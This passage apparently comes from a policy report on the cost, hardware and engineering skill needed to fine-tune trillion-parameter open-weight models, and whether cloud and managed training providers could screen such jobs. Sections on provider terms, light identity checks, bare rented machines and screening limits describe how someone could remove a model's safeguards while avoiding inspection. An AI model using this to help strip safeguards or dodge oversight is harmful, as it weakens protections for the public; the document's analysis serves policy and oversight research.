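
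On that assumption, Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would train at about 14 tokens a second. A thousand examples of 512 tokens would take around 10 hours, and ten million tokens would take eight days. This is an estimate, and it is less certain that the model would fit in memory. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, more than most single servers hold. At the precision of the download they take up about 1.5 terabytes, less than the machine for Kimi K2 had. KTransformers can run Kimi K2 Thinking directly from its 4-bit experts, but KVCache-AI's *KTransformers* guide instructs users to convert DeepSeek-V3 to 16 bits before training. Training an adapter for Kimi K3 on one machine depends largely on software that avoids this conversion.

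The GPUs would also need more memory than the smaller models require. Kimi K3's attention weights take up about 72 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of three ordinary gaming cards before training began.

The next table compares the runs on gaming cards. The times assume a constant speed, which for the 72-billion-parameter run is calculated from its 240 trillion operations a second.

| Model | What changes | GPUs | Host memory in the machine | Tokens per second | Ten million tokens |
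|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, dense | every weight | one RTX 3090 | 0.25 TB | 341 | 8 hours |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, dense | every weight | four RTX 4090s | 1.1 TB | about 550 | 5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | adapter | two RTX 4090s with 48 GB | at least 1.2 TB | 40 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | adapter | two RTX 4090s | 1.97 TB | 47 | 2.5 days |

### A dense model with 405 billion parameters

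Llama 3.1 405B has eleven times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, so it takes eleven times as much arithmetic per token. But because it is dense, the GPU can do all of that arithmetic efficiently by streaming one layer at a time. The following figures are estimates from tests on smaller models.

For LoRA, the machine would need 0.81 terabytes of host memory for the 16-bit weights, plus a little for the adapter. One layer takes about 6.4 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte card could hold the layer in use and the next one, leaving about 11 gigabytes for activations, some of which could be kept in host memory instead.

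Yang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, which together ran at 240 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the cards would process about 99 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B, and ten million tokens would take 28 hours. A single card at a quarter of that speed would need almost five days. LoRA should be slightly faster, because Yang and colleagues' run calculated gradients for every weight.

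Surprisingly, this makes the dense model look easier to adapt on such a machine than DeepSeek-V3. It needs less host memory, and with four cards it might train more than twice as fast as DeepSeek-V3 did with two. But this compares an estimate for the dense model with a measurement for DeepSeek-V3, and real runs usually have problems that an estimate misses.

Full-parameter fine-tuning would be much harder. At 14.2 GiB per billion parameters, it would need about 6.2 terabytes of host memory. Two layers and their gradients would need 26 gigabytes, more than an ordinary RTX 4090 has, so the software would have to divide each layer into smaller pieces.

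The largest dense model in the tests by Yang and Wen, Yuan and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues has 123 billion parameters. Snowflake and Lambda used offloading with the larger Llama 3.1 405B, but on data-center GPUs. Their runs show that offloading works with this model, but not how fast it would be on gaming cards.

### What "consumer hardware" means here

According to its developers, KTransformers can fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 with two to four RTX 4090s and enough host memory. The lower number is misleading because they tested it on two cards with 48 gigabytes each, while Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 with 24. Fine-tuning reportedly takes 70 gigabytes of GPU memory, and two standard cards have only 48 together. Three have 72, which leaves almost nothing to spare, so a buyer of standard cards would in practice need four.

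The other parts are less like those in a home computer. The tests used an Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C, a server processor with special instructions (AMX) for multiplying matrices. KTransformers also works on processors without AMX, including some AMD models, but AMX is recommended for speed. Memory matters more than the processor. According to Yang and Wen, consumer computers now take up to 256 gigabytes, a fifth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Terabytes of memory require a server or workstation board with many more slots.

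Such a machine is still a single computer that a small company or a well-paid hobbyist could own. Yuan and colleagues put the price of host memory at about $5 to $12 per gigabyte. At those prices, 1.3 terabytes cost $6,500 to $15,600, and 2 terabytes cost $10,000 to $24,000, before the GPUs, processor and other parts. Memory became scarce in 2026, and a buyer at the end of the year may have to pay more. At twice the upper price, 2 terabytes would cost $48,000. Most individuals could not afford the machine then, but an organization with a modest equipment budget could.

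Older servers are another option. Yang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on a workstation with DDR4, the previous generation of memory, and processors without AMX. KTransformers would run more slowly on such a machine, but a job that takes three days on the newer one would still be practical if it took a week or two.

### Large-memory desktops

In some desktops, the processor and the GPU share one pool of memory, so the GPU can use far more than a gaming card has. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* discusses an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes. Nvidia's DGX Spark and desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, which all came out in 2025, have up to 128 gigabytes.

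None of these can hold a trillion-parameter model as released. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* guide puts that model at about 600 gigabytes and offers a version compressed to about 1.8 bits per weight that takes up 240 gigabytes. The compressed version fits on the Mac, so the Mac can run it but may not be able to train it. Most of the evidence that adapters train well on quantized weights comes from 4-bit models, and rounding to fewer than 2 bits loses much more information.

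DeepSeek-V3 fits the Mac better. At 4 bits its weights take up about 0.34 terabytes, which would leave well over 100 gigabytes for an adapter and activations, so there should be enough memory for QLoRA-style training. Software is a bigger problem, since the ready-made KTransformers packages are for Linux computers with x86 processors, which Apple's current machines don't have. A 128-gigabyte desktop could hold at most about 250 billion parameters at 4 bits, with nothing left over for training.

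### Pooling home machines

People could also divide a model among several home computers connected over the internet. If each computer keeps a few layers and the matching part of the adapter, the computers never have to send each other the weights. They pass along the list of numbers that represents each token, and the error comes back the same way. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 14 kilobytes per token in each direction. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could send about 170 tokens a second, so upload speed alone would not rule this out.

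Petals, a volunteer network that started in 2022, used this approach to run and lightly fine-tune BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM is about a quarter the size of DeepSeek-V3, so this is only weak evidence for the largest models. Just holding DeepSeek-V3's weights at 4 bits would take fifteen 24-gigabyte cards, and Kimi K3 would take more than sixty. All the cards would have to stay online, or the group would need spares that hold the same layers. One server with enough host memory can do the job without that coordination.

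## Does renting someone else's machines remove the barrier?

Renting removes the barrier for most purposes. In November 2026, a node of eight B300 GPUs, which can hold Kimi K3 as released, rented for about $75 an hour. Managed training services charged $250 to $320 to train an adapter on ten million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3. A renter still has to find an available machine, and the company that owns it can refuse the job.

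Renters can either get a bare machine from a cloud provider and run whatever software they like on it, or use a managed training service. The managed service keeps control of the machines and the model, and carries out training steps on the customer's instructions.

### What a node costs

The research firm AIMultiple collects posted prices from 75 cloud providers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives the median on-demand price in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour for an H100, $4.61 for an H200, $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. The table shows the price of an eight-GPU node at eight times these rates and lists some large models whose weights fit on each node.

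| Node of eight | GPU memory | Price per hour | Price per day | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.64 TB | $31 | $753 | Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits |
| H200 | 1.13 TB | $37 | $885 | Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, Kimi K2 at 4 bits |
| B200 | 1.54 TB | $64 | $1,534 | DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits |
| B300 | 2.30 TB | $75 | $1,789 | Kimi K2 at 16 bits, Kimi K3 at about 4 bits |

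Some of these are a tight fit. Fireworks AI, which rents out GPUs and trains models for customers, lists its B200s with 180 gigabytes of memory each instead of 192. Eight of them have 1.44 terabytes, which is too little for Kimi K3 and leaves only 0.1 terabytes for everything besides DeepSeek-V3's weights. Training Kimi K3 on a single B300 node would also require software that can work with the model's 4-bit weights.

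At these prices, companies' published fine-tuning runs look cheap. Snowflake trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 405B in a day on one H100 node, which would now cost about $750. Renting more hardware can reduce the bill. Snowflake's run on two nodes took four hours, because the second node made offloading unnecessary, and would cost about $250. The smaller of ScienceOne-AI's two clusters for full-parameter fine-tuning, with 128 H100s, would cost about $500 an hour. The Kimi K3 reinforcement-learning run used 768 GPU-hours on GB300s, which would cost a customer about $15,400 at Fireworks AI's price of $20 per GPU-hour.

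Prices vary a lot around the median. Sarı found H200s for between $2.09 and $13.78 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists a whole H100 node from Amazon, paid in advance, at $47.76 an hour, about 50% more than the median. Customers can save nearly half by renting spot capacity, which the provider may take back at any time. Adapter training tolerates interruptions fairly well because it has little state to store, but the machine has to reload the whole model after each one.

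### Prices and supply in 2026

Rental prices rose in 2026, but by less than the most dramatic figure suggests. Sarı reports that the median for the newest group of GPUs went from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The November median is the midpoint between AMD's MI300X at $2.92 and Nvidia's B200 at $7.99, the middle two of the group's four GPUs. Nvidia had not released two of the four in October 2024, so much of the rise comes from more expensive chips joining the group.

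Prices for a single type of GPU are better evidence. The investor Tunguz reported in April 2026 that the B200 had reached $4.95 an hour on an index of rental prices, up from $2.31 in early March. Its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80 over the same period. That implies the H200 rose from about $2.03 to $3.15, so the shortage affected older chips too.

Machines are also hard to find. On November 5, providers confirmed stock for 30 percent of the H100 listings in AIMultiple's catalog, 15 percent of the B200 listings and 10 percent of the B300 listings. Many of the other listings have an unknown status, so the last figure doesn't mean that 90 percent of B300s were rented out. But the ranking is probably right, which means that the nodes best suited to the largest models, those with B300s, are the scarcest. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to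 trying to buy drugs. The research firm knows the difficulty first-hand because it helps AI companies find GPUs to rent.

A shortage like this mainly hurts companies that need hundreds of nodes for months. Someone who needs one node for a day can wait until one is free or pay more. If prices doubled again, Snowflake's one-day run would cost $1,500, still much less than the price of the memory alone for a machine that can do such work at home.

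### Why two cheap nodes are not a cluster

When a model doesn't fit on one node, the speed of the links between nodes starts to matter. Nutanix, a cloud software company, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B with LoRA on two servers, each with eight 96-gigabyte RTX Pro 6000 cards. That gives each server 768 gigabytes of GPU memory, slightly less than the 810 that the model's 16-bit weights take up. An ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet connection, which carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, joined the servers. Each node in DeepSeek's training cluster can exchange about 400 gigabytes a second with other nodes, or 50 per GPU.

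Nutanix used sharding, so each server stored half of the weights and had to fetch the other half over the network in both the forward and the backward pass. Nutanix also processed each batch in two parts, so each training step required four transfers of at least 405 gigabytes. At full network speed, the four transfers together would take a little over two minutes.

In practice, the steps took much longer. Nutanix puts the time per step at about 40 minutes and says that collecting a single layer moves around 50 gigabytes between the servers. A layer takes up only 6.4 gigabytes, so Nutanix seems to assume that each of a server's eight GPUs fetches its own copy. Transferring all 126 layers four times would then take 34 minutes per step. However, the full run of 36 steps took 8 hours and 24 minutes, or 14 minutes per step, including the time for testing the model after every second step. The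 40-minute figure is probably an estimate that turned out too high.

Even 14 minutes a step is slow. Each step covered at most 65,536 tokens, so the 16 cards processed no more than 78 tokens a second. Snowflake's 16 H100s processed almost 1,400 a second with the same model, about 18 times as many. This is partly because H100s are faster and Snowflake's 8-bit weights halved the data to move. But 16 H100s could do the arithmetic for one of Nutanix's steps in about 25 seconds, so Nutanix's cards must have spent most of the 14 minutes waiting for data.

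Two nodes from different sellers would be far slower. They might be in different cities, connected at one gigabit per second, in which case the four transfers would take about three and a half hours per step.

Pipeline parallelism could avoid most of this. If each node kept half of the layers, only the list of numbers representing each token would cross the network, at 33 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B. A batch of 65,536 tokens would send 2.1 gigabytes in each direction, taking 0.2 seconds each way on Nutanix's connection and 17 seconds on the one-gigabit line. Pipeline parallelism takes more work to set up than sharding, which existing tools handle almost automatically.

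Nutanix could also have avoided the network by keeping the weights in one server's host memory. Each server had 3.9 terabytes of it, nearly five times what the 16-bit weights need, but the team left offloading switched off. By the estimate for home machines, four gaming cards streaming this model from host memory would process about 99 tokens a second, more than Nutanix's sixteen cards did. The estimate may be too optimistic, but it suggests that adding a second node is sometimes the wrong way to get more memory.

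Slow links between nodes mainly hinder full-parameter fine-tuning, which usually needs several nodes for models of this size. A renter who only wants an adapter can often choose a single larger node instead.

### How a managed training service divides the work

Customers of a managed training service never handle the large model at all. Fireworks AI's *Serverless Training* describes an arrangement in which a program on the customer's own computer directs the training:

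1. The customer's program puts together a batch of examples and sends it to the service.
2. The service runs the forward and backward passes on its own copy of the model and updates the customer's adapter.
3. In reinforcement learning, the service also generates answers with the latest version of the adapter. The customer's program scores them and sends back the next batch.

The customer needs only an ordinary laptop. The service can be cheap because many customers, each with a separate adapter, share the cost of keeping one copy of the fixed weights in GPU memory.

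Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, works in the same way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker added Kimi K2 when it opened to everyone in December 2025. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, Fireworks offered LoRA training for it in a private preview, and customers had to request access. By late November, Fireworks had both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on its ordinary price list for training.

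Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes small training runs on two tasks. In one, Kimi K3 had to combine a few numbers to make a target number, and its score rose from about 80 percent of the maximum to nearly 100 percent in about ten training steps. In the other, it had to cross a grid without stepping into a hole, and it went from succeeding in about half of its attempts to succeeding in almost all of them. Both tasks are simple, and Fireworks chose them to advertise its product, but the results show that an adapter can change the behavior of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model within a few dozen steps. A run of about 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens takes 30 to 60 minutes and costs around $65, including the cost of generating answers.

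The Kimi K3 run on 64 GPUs generated at most 15.7 million tokens. At Fireworks' rates, generating and training on that many tokens would cost about $940, compared with about $15,400 for renting the machines.

### Which models the services offer

The table gives the price per million training tokens for the models with more than 400 billion parameters in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and in Fireworks' list for shared GPUs. Where there are two prices, the higher one is for longer texts.

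| Model | Total parameters | Tinker | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $25.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | not listed | $32.55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | $4.84 or $15.40 | not listed |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 billion | $5.61 or $11.23 | not listed |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | $14.58 | $14.58 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 594 billion | $1.50 or $3.00 | not listed |
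| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | $4.98 | $4.98 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 550 billion | 50 percent off for a limited time | not listed |

Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each, or half a million tokens, costs $12.50 to $16 through these services. The arithmetic for ten million tokens takes about 4.3 hours on one H100, which costs $17 at the median rental price. The services charge $250 to $320 for that many tokens, 15 to 19 times as much, and that has to cover memory, idle time and profit. The customer still pays far less than a day on a B300 node would cost.

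Fireworks customers who don't want to write a training program can also upload a dataset and pay $10 per million tokens for LoRA on any supported model with over 300 billion parameters. Full-parameter training costs $20 per million tokens on selected models, but most customers who want it rent dedicated GPUs by the hour. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* also recommends dedicated GPUs for models outside the shared pool. According to the company's *Own Your AI*, full-parameter training was available for models up to Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters.

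The services drop older models fairly quickly. Tinker retired Kimi K2.5 in July 2026 and marked DeepSeek-V3.1 for retirement in October. Neither company lists Llama 3.1 405B for shared GPUs. Someone who wants to change one of these models may have to rent a bare machine or find another service.

Customers can take their adapters with them when they leave a provider. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how to download an adapter from Tinker, and the company's software can also publish it on Hugging Face. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training* states that customers keep the weights they have trained and can merge an adapter with the public model on their own hardware. Together AI's *Download model* describes a similar option. A provider that closes a customer's account can't take back an adapter the customer has already downloaded.

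### What each kind of provider can see

A company that rents out bare machines knows who pays, which GPUs they use and for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally look at what is on the machine. A customer who rents a B300 node, downloads 1.5 terabytes and keeps the GPUs busy for nine hours could be fine-tuning Kimi K3 or running it as an office chatbot, and the bill would be much the same.

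A managed training provider sees far more, because every training example has to pass through its machines. It knows which model the customer is changing and holds the resulting adapter. In reinforcement learning, it also runs the model to generate answers. Fireworks lets customers keep the program that scores those answers on their own servers, so the company may see the answers but not how they are scored.

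A provider can have access to the data without examining it. How much Fireworks AI stores depends on the product. If a customer uploads a dataset for a fully managed job, the company keeps the dataset, checkpoints and training records. If the dataset stays in the customer's cloud storage, the company reads it during the job and keeps no copy. With the Training API, the customer's program directs the work and sends examples in short-lived batches, so there is no dataset file to store. Checkpoints and records last about 30 days by default.

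Short data storage is a selling point for customers such as hospitals and banks, which have good reasons to want a supplier that doesn't keep their records. But it also makes it harder to find out later how someone made an altered model. An automatic check during training would avoid this problem, because the data has to be readable while the GPUs work on it.

### What the terms forbid and who can sign up

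Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow the company to monitor what customers do on Tinker, by automated or manual review, but do not require it to. They ban illegal uses and uses that promote violence or harm, and let the company decide what else is "harmful or objectionable". No clause specifically addresses removing a model's safeguards. The general ban would probably cover someone who removed them to cause harm, but a researcher studying how well safeguards hold up might be within the rules.

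Thinking Machines has more specific rules for its own models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, forbids disabling or removing protective measures to produce prohibited content. The policy applies to Inkling wherever someone uses it. A customer who trains Kimi K3.1 Pro on the company's service has to follow Moonshot AI's license and the general terms instead.

Fireworks seems to have a similar general rule. An automated summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, mentions a list of banned content and a broad ban on "harmful or objectionable" material, which Fireworks interprets as it sees fit. Cloud providers' rules for bare machines are usually similar and ban crime, violence and attacks on other computers, but the provider is less likely to notice a violation.

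Identity checks are light. Tinker's customers must promise that their account details are accurate, that they aren't hiding their identity, and that they aren't on a sanctions list, but the terms don't mention any check of documents. At Fireworks AI, a customer only has to add a payment method to get a quota of 32 GPUs each of the H200, B200 and B300 types. The 32 B300s alone have 9.2 terabytes of memory, more than Kimi K3's weights take up at 16 bits, and would cost $480 an hour. The quota doesn't guarantee that the GPUs are available.

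A payment card offers some traceability because the issuing bank has usually verified the owner. This helps investigators afterward more than it helps a provider decide in advance whom to serve. The private preview of Kimi K3 training was stricter because Fireworks had to approve each request.

Thinking Machines can immediately suspend an account for breaking its rules. Customers normally get 30 days to download their work after their contracts end, but not if they were removed for a violation. This gives the company some power over a customer who is still training, if it notices the violation in time.

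### The law in the United States and the European Union

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks were based on President Trump's January 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

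Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. The 2021 order stayed in force, but two years after the proposal the department had still not issued a final rule. American cloud companies therefore began 2026 with no general duty to verify their customers' identities, although they had to comply with sanctions and export controls like any other business.

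Later American measures have dealt with foreign access to chips. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need a license if they knew that a customer based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval. Neither measure would require providers to ask American customers what a fine-tuning job is for.

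The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another developer's model also takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out how much computation that was, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable models and a third of 10^23 for others.

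### Why computation is a poor trigger

An ordinary fine-tuning job falls far below both the American and European thresholds. Biden's order provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and California's September 2025 law on frontier AI developers uses the same number. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on ten million tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^18 operations, one 45-millionth of that threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations would require fine-tuning it on 450 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to train the model originally.

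The European threshold scales with the size of the original training run, but the result is similar. Fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as the original training, so a modifier of DeepSeek-V3 would cross the one-third threshold only after about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the original 14.8 trillion. A job of ten million tokens is roughly one 500,000th of that amount. Even the lowest substitute threshold, a third of 10^23 operations, is 15,000 times the computation the job requires.

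Legislators could set a lower threshold, but one H100 does 2.2 × 10^18 operations in about an hour and a half. A threshold at that level would still miss weight editing, and it would cover nearly everyone who rents a GPU for an afternoon, including students and people who make short videos.

These thresholds were meant for original training runs, which determine most of what a model can do, and computation is a reasonable rough measure of that. Changing how a finished model behaves takes so little computation that the amount is almost no guide to how serious the change is. A rule about altered models would have to depend on something else, such as which model a customer is changing or how the result behaves, and a managed training service already has that information.

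### Can providers act as a checkpoint?

The argument for relying on providers is strongest for managed training services. Few companies can keep a 2.8-trillion-parameter model ready for training, so regulators would have few companies to deal with. These companies see the data and know the model. They also hold the finished adapter before the customer does, so they could test it with a set of harmful requests before allowing a download. This would work even if the training data seemed innocent, because the company would be testing the result of the training. A few hundred test questions would add little to the cost of a $250 training job.

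The customers of these services are also the people for whom hardware matters most. Someone who can't operate a large model without help depends on such a service, and a refusal might end the attempt. Checking customers could therefore be useful even if some people can avoid the checks. Banks have to check their customers, and few people think this is pointless just because criminals can use cash.

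The main argument against relying on cloud providers to turn customers away is that those customers can try another provider, and no provider has to tell the others about a refusal. AIMultiple tracks 75 providers in several countries, and most of them rent out bare machines whose contents they don't inspect. A person with a suitable server doesn't need a provider, and once one person publishes an adapter, others can use it instead of modifying the model themselves.

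Screening also produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one training job in 10,000 is meant to remove safeguards, and a test catches 95 percent of those jobs but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag about 1,000 ordinary ones and nine or ten harmful ones. The provider would have to review about a hundred legitimate jobs for each harmful one, and many would involve sensitive data. A company that competes on price and privacy has little reason to do this unless its competitors must do the same.

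On balance, managed services look like a workable checkpoint for their own customers, and bare machines do not. A service that runs the whole job can inspect it, while a company that only supplies the hardware would have to search its customers' machines to learn as much. If every managed service tested adapters before releasing them, people with harmful aims could still rent a node for $75 an hour, but they would have to install the software, load the model and get the training to work themselves.

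## How much of the barrier is engineering skill?

Getting a trillion-parameter model to train on a rented machine can take weeks of an engineer's work, while the machine costs a few hundred dollars a day. For someone who avoids managed services, skill can therefore be a bigger obstacle than hardware. But skill is easier to share than hardware, because once one team publishes working software, others can download it.

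### Workshop Labs and Kimi K2 Thinking

Workshop Labs, an AI startup, ran into this obstacle when it tried to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking in early 2026. The standard libraries failed or stalled, even though the company appeared to have enough memory for the job. The model takes up 594 gigabytes, and the company's node of eight H200s had 1.13 terabytes of GPU memory, which left almost half free for an adapter and activations.

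Members of the team described their next steps on the discussion site Hacker News in March. One of them, addiefoote8, wrote that Hugging Face's software would have been messy to use for this model, so the team built its own training program. They started with PrimeRL, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, and added Kimi's design to it. They then checked their version against Moonshot AI's own online service. This check matters because a copy with one wrong detail may still write fluent text.

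Training was very slow at first, at 125 tokens a second. One reason was that the program sharded the model, so each GPU had to collect a layer's complete weights before processing its tokens. Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts per layer, which take up about 34 gigabytes when expanded to 16 bits, and each token uses only eight of them. The team switched to expert parallelism, which moves tokens between GPUs instead of weights. Together with many smaller improvements, this raised the speed to 6,660 tokens a second on the same node.

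By the standard formula, the eight GPUs were originally doing about 0.3 percent of the arithmetic they are capable of, and about 16 percent after the improvements. Before the improvements, they were less than three times as fast as the home machine with two gaming cards, which trained the same model at 47 tokens a second.

### What the speed-up was worth

At the median November price of about $37 an hour for an H200 node, the two speeds lead to very different bills.

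| Training tokens | Time at 125 tokens a second | Rental | Time at 6,660 tokens a second | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 67 minutes | $41 | 75 seconds | under $1 |
| 10 million | 22 hours | $820 | 25 minutes | $15 |
| 1 billion | 93 days | $82,000 | 42 hours | $1,540 |

For a single run on ten million tokens, making the program 53 times faster saves about $800. Someone who needs only one altered model could wait a day for the slow program. The speed matters much more to people who train on large datasets or need many attempts. Fifty such runs would cost $41,000 with the slow program and less than $800 with the fast one.

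Getting the model to train at all was probably the most valuable part of the work, because patience would not have helped without it.

Speed also affects whether avoiding managed services makes sense. The slow program costs about $82 per million tokens in rent, while Thinking Machines charges as little as $4.84 for Kimi K2.6, which is the same size. The fast program costs about $1.54, which fits addiefoote8's statement that the company's code was cheaper per token than anything on the market, at least ignoring the engineers' salaries. A less skilled renter would pay far more than the service charges, and so would have good reason to use a company that can inspect the training data.

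Workshop Labs planned to publish its code within a week or two, after testing whether doing so would make dangerous biological work much easier. The team expected it would not. It is unclear whether the release went ahead. Testing first only makes sense if a lack of good training software was holding some people back.

### Runs that finish but train the wrong thing

Some of the worst problems with very large models cause no crash or error message, so the user may not notice that anything is wrong.

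*Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) describes several engineering problems from work on Kimi K2 Thinking at the research group Mind Lab. One comes from small differences in calculation between the program that generates answers in reinforcement learning and the program that trains on them. Suppose that, for the same token, the router scores two experts at 0.501 and 0.499 in the first program but at 0.498 and 0.502 in the second. The token then goes to different experts in the two programs, and the training adjusts an expert that had no part in producing the answer.

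To solve this, Mind Lab recorded which experts the answer-generating program chose and made the training program choose the same ones. But the recording had errors. The generating program numbered all the model's layers, while the training program counted only the layers with experts, so if a model begins with one ordinary layer, every record is off by one layer. The generating program also made extra copies of busy experts and gave them new numbers, which referred to different experts in the training program. Jiang reports that, in practice, training followed completely wrong experts.

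Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, found a similar problem with Kimi K3. The model calculates certain scores from two sets of weights. These weights don't change when the model is only being run, so software for running models multiplies the two sets once, when it loads the model, and stores the result. Reinforcement learning changes the weights after every step, but the software kept using the old result. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) write in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that this was "silently corrupting our rollouts", the answers the model was learning from. The company fixed it by recalculating the stored result each time new weights arrived.

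These errors all come from having two programs that must agree. Supervised fine-tuning avoids them because the answers already exist, so it needs only one program. It has other problems, such as adapters that the software attaches to the wrong place or never loads. But someone who wants a visible change in behavior can check for it fairly easily by asking the finished model some questions. Silent errors would waste that person's time and money more often than they would fool them. They are more dangerous to a company that needs a small improvement in a model's work and can't tell it from noise.

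### A new architecture

Kimi K2 resembles DeepSeek-V3 closely, so most software for one needed only modest changes for the other. Kimi K3 was much less familiar. LMSYS lists several assumptions that no longer held:

- In ordinary attention, the model stores a record of every token and never changes it, so software can safely reuse the record of a shared opening passage. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, the model keeps a summary of fixed size and overwrites it at every token. The software now has to copy the summary before it continues from a shared passage.
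- A layer normally works on what the previous layer passes on, but K3's layers also draw on the outputs of much earlier ones. Training software that splits a model into stages expected to send one block of numbers from each stage to the next. The engineers packed the earlier outputs into the same block.
- K3's experts work on a compressed version of each token and use a new mathematical function. None of the existing fast code for experts worked without changes.
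- Training software often splits a long text among GPUs in a zigzag order, to give each one a similar amount of work. The new attention layers need a continuous stretch of text, so the software has to rearrange it before those layers and put it back afterward.

RadixArk, the company whose team builds SGLang and Miles, made these repairs with Moonshot AI and NVIDIA. Engineers from AMD and several smaller companies helped. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot AI published some of the difficult code itself, including fast routines for the new attention layers and for moving tokens between experts.

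The Miles team wrote its correctness checks before it worked on the training recipe. One check takes a single answer from the first round and has both the training program and the program that generates answers score it after every step, using the latest adapter. If the two scores rise and fall together, the generating program must be using the updated adapter. Confirming that the adapter's file arrived intact would not be enough, because the program might receive the file without using it.

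Another check runs the same tokens through two versions of the software, or through the same version with the work divided differently, and compares every intermediate result and gradient. The results don't have to match exactly, since identical arithmetic gives slightly different answers on different sets of GPUs. The team first measured these harmless differences and then looked for larger ones. A simpler test stops the run if an update to the adapter changes none of its weights.

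In the 12-hour run, the two programs' probabilities differed by a small, constant amount, which LMSYS attributed to generating answers with 4-bit weights. Feng and Bertoncini found about the same gap when both programs used 16 bits, which suggests that the compression may not have been the main cause.

Skill also reduced how much hardware Applied Compute needed. When it updated all of K3's weights, a few lines of ordinary code for the new mathematical function made the software keep six copies of an intermediate result. With about 100,000 tokens on each GPU, the copies took up more than 100 gigabytes. Feng and Bertoncini rewrote the function to keep only its input and recalculate the rest, which saved about 90 gigabytes per GPU, a third of a B300's memory. They also had the software send gradients to host memory in small pieces. With both changes, each copy of the training job needed about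 40 percent fewer GPUs.

A full checkpoint of K3 takes up about 28 terabytes, or ten bytes per parameter, and writing one to shared storage would have taken 75 to 90 minutes. The team made this 2.2 to 4.4 times faster, depending on the storage system, by bypassing the operating system's file cache. Adapter checkpoints are so much smaller that saving them is hardly a problem.

### How long the skill stays scarce

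One way to measure scarcity is to count the days from a model's release to the first public recipe for training it. Some recipes are undated and earlier ones may exist, so the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are upper limits.

| Model | Weights released | Early public recipe | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | Meta's own software, the same day | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | ScienceOne-AI, March 7, 2025 | at most 71 days |
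| Kimi K2 | July 11, 2025 | KTransformers with LLaMA-Factory, November 2025 | at most about four months |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | Miles, the same day | none |

Llama 3.1 405B has the same basic design as Meta's smaller models, so existing software mostly worked. Meta's *Llama-recipes v.0.0.3 Release Notes* announced adapter training on compressed weights split across several GPUs, and stated that all components worked with the new models. An outside user soon showed that this kind of training was practical. *outputs/out/qlora-llama3_1-405b*, a Hugging Face page online by August 7 at the latest, records an adapter trained on eight GPUs. Snowflake also released its software for fine-tuning the model on one node.

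For DeepSeek-V3, the date in the table is when ScienceOne-AI created the public project for its *DeepSeek-671B-SFT-Guide* (2025). HPC-AI's adapter recipe may have been earlier. It is undated, but it also covers DeepSeek-R1, which came out 25 days after V3. MindSpore, a project for Huawei's Ascend chips, published code and a tutorial for updating all of DeepSeek-V3's weights, so the recipes were not limited to Nvidia hardware.

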